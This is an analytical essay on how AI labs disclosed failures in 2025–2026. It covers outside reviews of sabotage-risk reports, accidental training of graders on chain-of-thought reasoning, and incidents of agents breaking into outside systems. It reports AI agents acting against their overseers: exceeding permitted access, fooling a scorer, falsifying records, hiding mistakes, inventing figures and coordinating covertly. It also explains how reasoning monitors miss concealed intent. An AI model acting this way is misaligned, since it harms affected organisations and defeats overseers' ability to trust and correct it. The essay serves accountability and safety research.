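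One of the bugs partly repeated an earlier one. In December 2024 engineers found that Claude's software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a second bug with much the same effect. A later check on the December workaround might have revealed the second bug, although it appeared only under certain conditions and was hard to reproduce.

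Anthropic gave the most technical detail of the three labs, but it also had the least embarrassing failure to describe. Some users suspected that the company was secretly making Claude worse to cope with demand, and a long explanation of the bugs helped to answer them. OpenAI had more to lose by admitting that it had ignored its testers' doubts about a model that could harm vulnerable people. Critics who reward detail alone would rank Anthropic's account far ahead, even though precise detail about servers is much less damaging to a company than an admission of bad judgement.

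### What METR saw at Anthropic

The public had to take all of these accounts on trust. A few organisations have examined a lab's claims with inside access. They include Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's account of a grading error, and METR, which has published the most about how it works with a lab. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including passages it planned to hide from the public, and invited it to comment.

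According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff also received a draft of an internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's safety level. They asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent.

Anthropic at first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence for outside review, because Anthropic seems not to have known that its answer might be wrong until METR followed up.

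Anthropic had limited the subject to sabotage by the model itself, leaving out other dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. METR could ask for more evidence about sabotage, but it depended on what Anthropic was willing to provide. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and managed to speak to one. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

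Anthropic also decided which passages to hide. METR compared the redacted and full versions and judged that the cuts were justified, since they covered matters such as training methods that competitors could use. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication but made no changes.

In early 2026, METR reviewed another of Anthropic's reports, about Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low. However, Anthropic's argument that the model could not do the work of a junior researcher relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it soon could. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

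Anthropic revised its report after reading the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two of its significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the earlier one, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. If METR had published only the later version, readers would have thought Anthropic's original reasoning was sounder than it was.

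This time Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It didn't, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell how many unfavourable ones a lab has blocked. METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let labs remove only sensitive details. The review also came too late to affect the launch, because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks.

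### Who controls the scope and the framing

In September 2026 a critic on LessWrong argued that people who care about safety were treating the labs too much like well-meaning colleagues. The critic expected labs under competitive pressure to avoid outright lies and instead use tactics they could defend if caught, such as setting a narrow scope for outside evaluators, leaving awkward items out of a report or choosing a convenient moment to publish. The critic argued that labs should get little credit for essays and incident reports, which are easy to produce, and that people should save their goodwill for steps that require a lab to give something up.

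A review's scope matters most when the lab knows where its problems are. Suppose one of a lab's ten training projects has a serious fault. A reviewer who picks four projects at random has a 40% chance of including the faulty one. If the lab knows about the fault and picks the four itself, that chance can fall to zero, and the public learns nothing from a clean review. If the lab doesn't know about the fault, its choice weakens the review much less, which may be why METR's question about the chain of thought was so productive.

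OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not involve outsiders in examining how agents had compromised its own systems, an incident that several researchers found more worrying.

Defenders of limited access usually argue that it is better than none. If METR had refused to work on Anthropic's terms in 2025, Anthropic would probably have published its mistaken belief about the chain of thought. Small evaluators also learn by doing this work, and they can ask for more access next time. But limited access can be worse than none if people treat a review of one report as approval of the whole company.

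The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The LessWrong critic wanted evaluators to refuse limited reviews only when the lab sets the scope and the public isn't told about the limits, and METR had listed the limits of both its reviews at length. The critic also accepted that pressure could make labs less open, especially if it fell mainly on the labs that disclose most. The critic suggested that giving up approval rights over evaluators' publications would be a sacrifice that deserved goodwill, and put the chance that a leading lab would give up those rights within a year at about 10%.

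### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for labs to let in outside evaluators who would report incidents and monitor safety practices. He said Anthropic would do this even if nobody else did. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Neither had settled who would pay the evaluators or what they could publish.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. The article also describes an open letter from a group of evaluators who argued that nobody should do this job while doing other significant business with the same lab. Non-profits avoid that conflict but have less money. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026),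 the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

Publication was harder to agree on. In October, Reuters reported that both labs had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to redactions without revealing the redacted material.

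That is close to the step the LessWrong critic had thought unlikely, and it came within weeks, but it applies only to some evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

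METR's access is limited too, since its staff can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter for safety. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it writes, since a model that did might reason in ways nobody could read. Without access to the architecture, METR may have to keep taking the company's word for this.

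OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised because they did not give the assessors employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord it had signed with other companies at the White House in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz took this omission as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from that pledge, though he hoped the first phase would lead to it.

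## Chain-of-thought training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that they had mistakenly let the system that scored a model's work during training read the model's chain of thought. Redwood Research commented publicly on both reports, which makes these cases the closest available test of the two sides' claims. If criticism makes labs secretive, Anthropic should have reported less afterwards, and OpenAI should have kept quiet about its own errors. If criticism gets failures fixed, Anthropic should have corrected the error sooner than it otherwise would have.

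### Why a grader should not read the reasoning

Models often write in their chain of thought that they are about to cheat. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

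An invented example shows how a lab can lose this advantage. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the problem honestly in 20, fails in 30, and cheats in the other 50 by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. In 40 of those 50, it first writes in its reasoning that it will do so. A grader that checks only the code and misses the trick rewards all 70 passing attempts. Training then makes cheating more common, but anyone who reads the reasoning can still identify four out of five cheats.

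If the grader reads the reasoning and gives zero to any attempt that admits to cheating, it rewards 30 attempts, including 20 honest ones and 10 that cheat without admitting it. Training makes both kinds more common, and the admissions disappear. An overseer reading the reasoning would think the cheating had stopped, even though a third of the rewarded attempts were cheats.

The OpenAI researchers saw something similar when they deliberately penalised their model for reasoning that revealed cheating. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intent. A smaller amount did some good. Much of the debate over the accidental cases is therefore about whether they involved enough of this training to do harm.

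### Three incidents at Anthropic

The earliest incident involved Claude Opus 4 and came to light when METR questioned Anthropic about its 2025 sabotage report. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Redwood's critique by Alex Mallen and colleagues, attributes the incident to miscommunication. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out of the scoring.

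On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Later incidents that exposed the chain of thought to training therefore departed from a practice the company had stated publicly.

Anthropic disclosed the next incident in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, reporting that a technical error had let the reward signal depend on the model's reasoning in less than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share occurred late in training.

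Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed a different and much larger technical error, which had affected about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The faulty episodes came from computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not give separate percentages for either model, though Redwood later used the 8% figure for all three.

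The February card had therefore given readers a false impression of Opus 4.6. If the larger error affected that model about as much as it affected Mythos Preview, the true share of exposed episodes was at least 800 times the published share. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew this in February. A lab can honestly report the error it has found while missing a bigger one of the same kind, and outsiders who praise its candour can't tell when this has happened.

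Nobody knows how much harm the exposure did. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain about the effects, but that the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. Some test results are consistent with that concern. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, while earlier models had almost never managed it. But the models differ in many other ways, so these results can't show that the error was responsible.

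### The charge of inadequate process

Mallen and colleagues objected to the Mythos Preview error because Anthropic had made a similar one before. They argued that after finding the small fault in Opus 4.6, the company should have reworked its development process so that reasoning could not leak into the scoring again. They did not claim that the Mythos Preview error made the model dangerous.

Mallen and colleagues worry more that a careless engineer could also train a model on the safety tests that a lab keeps out of training. If a model trains on scenarios that resemble the lab's traps for misbehaviour, for example, it may learn to recognise the traps. They expect such mistakes to become more common as labs hand over development to AI systems, which currently tend to do well on work that somebody might check and could easily miss a fault like this one.

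Anthropic had conceded much of this before its critics wrote. In the update, the company said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* mentions the admission. The critics were pressing Anthropic to act on a weakness it had already admitted, a milder accusation than their title suggests.

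One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argued in defence that the faulty episodes mostly involved tasks with a checkable result. If a program only tests whether a model filled in a spreadsheet correctly, also receiving the model's reasoning doesn't change the result, so the sloppy engineering would have done no damage in such cases.

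Others replied that a grading model may well apply general rules of conduct in addition to checking the result, and that even one asked only about the result would tend to mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports them. The company wrote that in some cases the reasoning had reached preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is and whose scores could depend on anything in the text. The 8% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of episodes in which reasoning affected the score.

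The critics concede that Anthropic's safety case relied little on the chain of thought, which seems fair. Anthropic had written that it has little confidence that any frontier model will give a complete account of its reasoning. It did rely on tests of whether Mythos Preview could keep a secret, but it ran them on versions that had been through the faulty training, so the results should reflect any damage unless the model deliberately underperformed.

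Even a perfect fix for the accidents would have solved only part of the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training pressure on the chain of thought, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to score, and what it learns there may carry over to its private reasoning. New Claude models also start by imitating transcripts from older ones, a chain that Anthropic traces back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

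### What an audit would have caught

In an appendix, Mallen and colleagues estimate that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They also estimate that building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Both figures are guesses, but the arithmetic behind the first is easy to check.

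They propose that somebody read 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring system received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, each sample has a 92% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 100 look fine is

0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002

or about 0.02%. At two minutes a sample, the audit would take a little over three hours and would miss the error about once in 4,000 tries. It would do badly against the smaller error. If 0.01% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one in 100 samples is

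1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. The table adds the share that OpenAI later reported for one of its models.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the small error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 samples at the same speed would take 1,000 hours, so it would be unreasonable to blame Anthropic for not finding the small error by sampling at random. But both errors were confined to particular kinds of task, and reading a few samples from every kind might have exposed even the small one. Mallen and colleagues also suggest checking the most influential parts of training more closely, such as the end.

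The calculation assumes that an auditor who sees a fault will recognise it. Someone checking whether scores are sensible could read a transcript that includes the reasoning and see nothing wrong, because nobody had told them the reasoning shouldn't be there. The critics make the same point, and think that miscommunication may have continued after Opus 4. The lab also may not have a representative sample to read before a training run starts, so an audit might have come too late for Opus 4.6 but in time for Mythos Preview.

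Software can do this check on a larger scale. The critics describe a test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the scorer had access to the reasoning. A commenter pointed out that software companies routinely run such automatic tests before they release anything, and guessed that Anthropic's safety and infrastructure staff had not been talking to each other. By the negligence test, two weeks of an engineer's time was a small burden for this precaution, and Anthropic had been warned twice that it needed one.

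### OpenAI's own cases

The critique had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic failed. OpenAI's models readily described their plans to misbehave, and the critics had heard that staff there put a lot of effort into protecting the chain of thought.

OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of error automatically, ran it on past training runs and found that some of its graders had been reading the models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored about 1.5% of attempts.

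The critique's comparison was therefore partly wrong. OpenAI's share was smaller than Anthropic's, and OpenAI's models may still be easier to monitor. The critics sensibly hedged with "seemingly", but when they praised OpenAI, it had apparently not yet run the search that would find its errors, while Anthropic had already published its own. The disclosure model in "How criticism can discourage disclosure" predicts this problem, since outsiders can't easily distinguish a lab with no failures from one that hasn't looked for them.

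OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little harm. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in their scores. Its measure of how well overseers can learn what a model is doing from its chain of thought also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

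Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. For example, if news of the error had raised someone's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 1% to 2%, OpenAI's evidence would lower it to 1.2%.

The remaining doubt comes from effects too small or too narrow for OpenAI's tests to detect. Graders with slightly different instructions disagree now and then even when none of them can see the reasoning. If they disagree 3% of the time, a test may not notice that access to the reasoning changes 1% of scores. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of that and the reasoning swayed 1% of its scores, the affected text would amount to

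10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thinks this amount of training could be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training does damage. OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret for commercial reasons.

Redwood also imagines a model that mentions a goal of seeking power in one in every 1,000 of the attempts that the faulty grader scored. The grader marks down only those attempts. The model learns to stop mentioning the goal, but the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the general measure of monitorability doesn't change. Such attempts would make up 0.0015% of the total. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Based on the guess of ten trillion tokens, that would still be 150 million tokens of training the model not to mention the goal.

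OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood gave about a 3% chance to the broader possibility that the training had taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or something similarly worrying. Even if that had happened, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence that the models had bad goals.

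OpenAI had also tested how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples than the training of any affected model had, and they did not produce substantial changes. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the traits OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear faster, and Redwood asked OpenAI to test for that next.

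### Reading what a lab leaves out

OpenAI's account is more or less reassuring depending on how readers treat the missing information, and Redwood tried three approaches. If readers assume that whatever OpenAI left out would support its conclusion, the account looks very reasonable. If they ignore any claim made without evidence, it looks somewhat weaker, because in several places OpenAI says that something is fine without showing why. Redwood's own judgment came closest to this second approach. If readers assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade, the account is "absolutely not convincing".

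These approaches correspond roughly to different degrees of leniency. Assuming the worst would be harsh here, because the size of a training run is a real trade secret and OpenAI had reported the error itself. Assuming the best would give labs little reason to publish their evidence. The middle approach rewards a lab for each gap it fills. Redwood complained in its first draft that crucial facts were missing, and OpenAI responded by adding answers to all of Redwood's most important questions before publication. Private review thus led the company to disclose more information within days without revealing its trade secrets.

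### Whether the critique changed anything

Commenters on the forum copy of the critique noted that Anthropic's larger error, which affected Mythos Preview, had also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7, and that Opus 4.8 had much less exposure. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, about seven weeks after disclosing the problem.

The timing doesn't show that the critics caused the improvement. Anthropic knew about the error before its critics, who learned of it from Anthropic's own update, and a company that has just found such a bug would normally fix it whether or not anyone complained. Anthropic's description of how it trained Opus 4.8 doesn't include the training dates, so the fix may have come before the critique. The exposure in Opus 4.7 is likewise not evidence that Anthropic ignored its critics, because much of that model's training had probably finished before they published.

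The critics had mainly asked for a better process, and a lower number for one model does not show that Anthropic has one. Anthropic could have fixed this bug without preventing the next one. Stronger evidence would be an automatic check like OpenAI's, run before every training run.

There is also no good evidence that the critique prompted OpenAI's search. OpenAI may have started building its detector before the critique, given the effort its staff were reportedly already making. It may equally have started because Anthropic's disclosure made OpenAI's engineers wonder about their own systems, in which case the criticism of that disclosure may have made no difference.

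The evidence on secrecy is clearer, and neither lab behaved as the case for leniency would predict. Anthropic kept publishing figures for its later models after the critique, although each new figure could draw more criticism. OpenAI had seen how Redwood's staff treated Anthropic, and it still showed them its draft and published its own errors. But this was a weak test, because the critics had thanked Anthropic, their readers were mostly specialists, and no customer had lost anything. Once Anthropic had published a figure for Mythos Preview, specialists would also have noticed if the next card had left it out. A lab that had never mentioned the subject would not face that pressure.

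## How the 2026 agent break-ins came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several labs got into systems they had no permission to use, mostly during training or testing. Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept quiet about their grading errors, but a break-in leaves evidence in another company's systems, and that company may publish it before the lab does.

### Dates and delays

Blank cells in the table mark unknown dates.

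| Case | Happened | Lab found out | Told those affected | First made public | Known delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 7 days to find out, 1 more for OpenAI to publish |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | 10 September | | 84 days from access to notice |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | | | 4 September, by outside researchers | Months from event to publication |
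| Anthropic, three companies | | July | | 30 July, by Anthropic | At most 9 days from discovery to publication |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | | September, by Anthropic | About 7 months to find out |
| Meta | | | | 5 August, by Meta | |
| Google | May | | | September, by the press | About 4 months from event to publication |
| OpenAI, four further cases | | | | 16 October, by OpenAI | Months from event to publication |
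| OpenAI, email scripts | | | | 18 November, by OpenAI | A few weeks from event to publication |

OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved in the attack a week after it ended. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) gives a harsher account, which wrongly has Hugging Face informing OpenAI of the hack weeks later.

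The Australian government waited much longer to be told. An OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. Until then, officials had no word from OpenAI that they should look for damage. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia is conducting a forensic investigation. How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on when it found out, which the table leaves blank. If the company knew in June, it withheld the news for almost three months. If it found out in September, it disclosed the break-in quickly, and critics would be right to fault its poor monitoring but wrong to accuse it of secrecy.

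*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its first three breaches by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement. The review must have taken place between 21 and 30 July, so Anthropic published within nine days. The break-ins were months old, and nobody had detected them at the time. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led to the discovery of another lab's failures. The disclosure model in "How criticism can discourage disclosure" leaves out this benefit because it goes to the public rather than to the lab that disclosed first.

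### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, agents in its training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, a software package store, on 12 May. The first note asked other agents for a file that its writer could not reach. By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both this and the notes.

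On 27 June an alert led on-call staff to similar activity in a test of the models' hacking skills. They advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and told its vendor about the flaw within a day or so. But the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' notes, or did not see why they mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

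The length of OpenAI's disclosure lag depends on which of these events starts the clock:

| The clock starts when | Days until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |
|---|---|
| A team sees agents exchanging notes and using the internet, about 26 May | 56 |
| Staff trace an alert to similar activity, 27 June | 24 |
| Staff find that agents control an internal service, 5 July | 16 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 1 |

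The attack had not yet happened during those 56 days, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI hid it. But the events of May and June were themselves safety incidents. OpenAI later treated similar behaviour as worth reporting. Two of the six cases it published in September involved agents that improvised ways to communicate. If OpenAI had published the May episode in June, other labs could have checked whether their agents were doing the same, and its own security leaders might have read about the notes before they restarted the tests.

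### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack, but according to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned odd activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing then linked it to Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

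On 20 July, it emerged that OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same break-in. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and soon corrected some of them. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release model" in its first account was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI staff made the improvised message board public on 5 August in a talk at a security conference. The August report added the warnings from May to July and described how agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure by 19 July.

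A company that publishes one day after a discovery will get things wrong, and critics should allow for that. Omitting the 5 July episode is harder to excuse. OpenAI's security staff had found agents in control of an internal service only 16 days before the first account, and the attack on Hugging Face began from the rebuilt version of that service. Perhaps nobody had yet connected the two incidents. Even so, the omission led readers in July to think a highly isolated test had failed once, when it had failed repeatedly.

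### What METR and Redwood added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on it at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released.

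The investigators' biggest addition was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce a correct answer to any task within hours of finding each other. But the agents' reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check.

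The agents went beyond the familiar cheating of looking up answers. They had spent days trying to deceive the system that judged them, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications of the agents' own records. Many had noted that attacking another company was outside their task before doing it. Hugging Face's staff could not have seen any of this. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, which may be a fair description of its conduct on Hugging Face's servers.

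OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the answer, although it still names looking up solutions as a primary driver. It attributes the persistence to the 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents. METR supplied part of this missing information. The instructions told agents to use only one intended method and claimed that any other would fail, so vague instructions were probably not to blame for the attack.

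### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. After they objected that the data had gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200, which OpenAI had found with a much simpler search for agents that used the message board. The larger set changed their understanding. They had thought one common word on the board referred to a stage of a project, but learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name.

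METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators needed the free use because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

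OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier episodes in training, the company's response, and the takeover of its own infrastructure. So outsiders have checked what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but there is only OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew beforehand, which matters more for deciding whether the company was careless.

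In a footnote, the investigators admit to some leniency of their own. They knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Concern about discouraging labs therefore influenced the only independent account of the year's worst incident, and readers can't tell what a team with no future access to protect would have written. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and study their training data.

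### Anthropic's second look

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. The prospect of outside review had again led Anthropic to find a mistake before the reviewers did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

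This result is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5's malicious upload to PyPI, because the model described the situation as a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake and Claude seemed to think its targets were simulated. After more tests, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the targets were real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.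 Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs, and that it had limited its early analysis to disclose quickly.

Both labs' first accounts made their failures look less serious than their later accounts did. Critics who punish labs for every correction give them a reason to publish later or never revise. But many people read only the first account, so a lab also benefits from publishing a mild account first and a frank one later. Critics can deal with this by judging a lab on its final account and checking whether the lab plainly states what it got wrong, as Anthropic did.

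METR got better terms from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

### The wiki and OpenAI's reporting rules

On 4 September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says they found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

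OpenAI had known about the episode and chosen not to publish it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company's reasons were that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Neither reason is absurd, since nobody had broken into anything, but the company's standards had let it decide alone and in private that the public did not need to know. In a post on X that Gizmodo quotes, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

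OpenAI published them on 16 September, 12 days after the researchers' report. Under the new framework, employees can flag an incident, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate. The rules cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to deployment. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern. OpenAI may also publish before it has fixed the problem. Under these rules, OpenAI would have found it hard to justify saying nothing about the wiki.

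This is one of the clearest examples of criticism changing how a lab discloses failures. OpenAI might have written such rules eventually, since it was already reviewing its response to incidents after the one at Hugging Face. But it announced them the day after outsiders exposed a case it had not disclosed, and said the rules would cover cases of that kind.

The framework came with six reports. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself during training that included instructions to hide mistakes from users. In another, a model found a key online, used it without authorisation, and then invented the figures it couldn't find. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered several of the cases. The reports were published 38 days after the newest case was found on 9 August, 69 days after the notes were found on 9 July, and 114 days after the invented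 figures were found on 25 May. One of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

The notes never left OpenAI's servers, so outsiders would probably never have learned about them otherwise. This makes the report on them better evidence of openness than the announcement about Hugging Face. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found OpenAI's address in their own records, so OpenAI had little chance of staying hidden.

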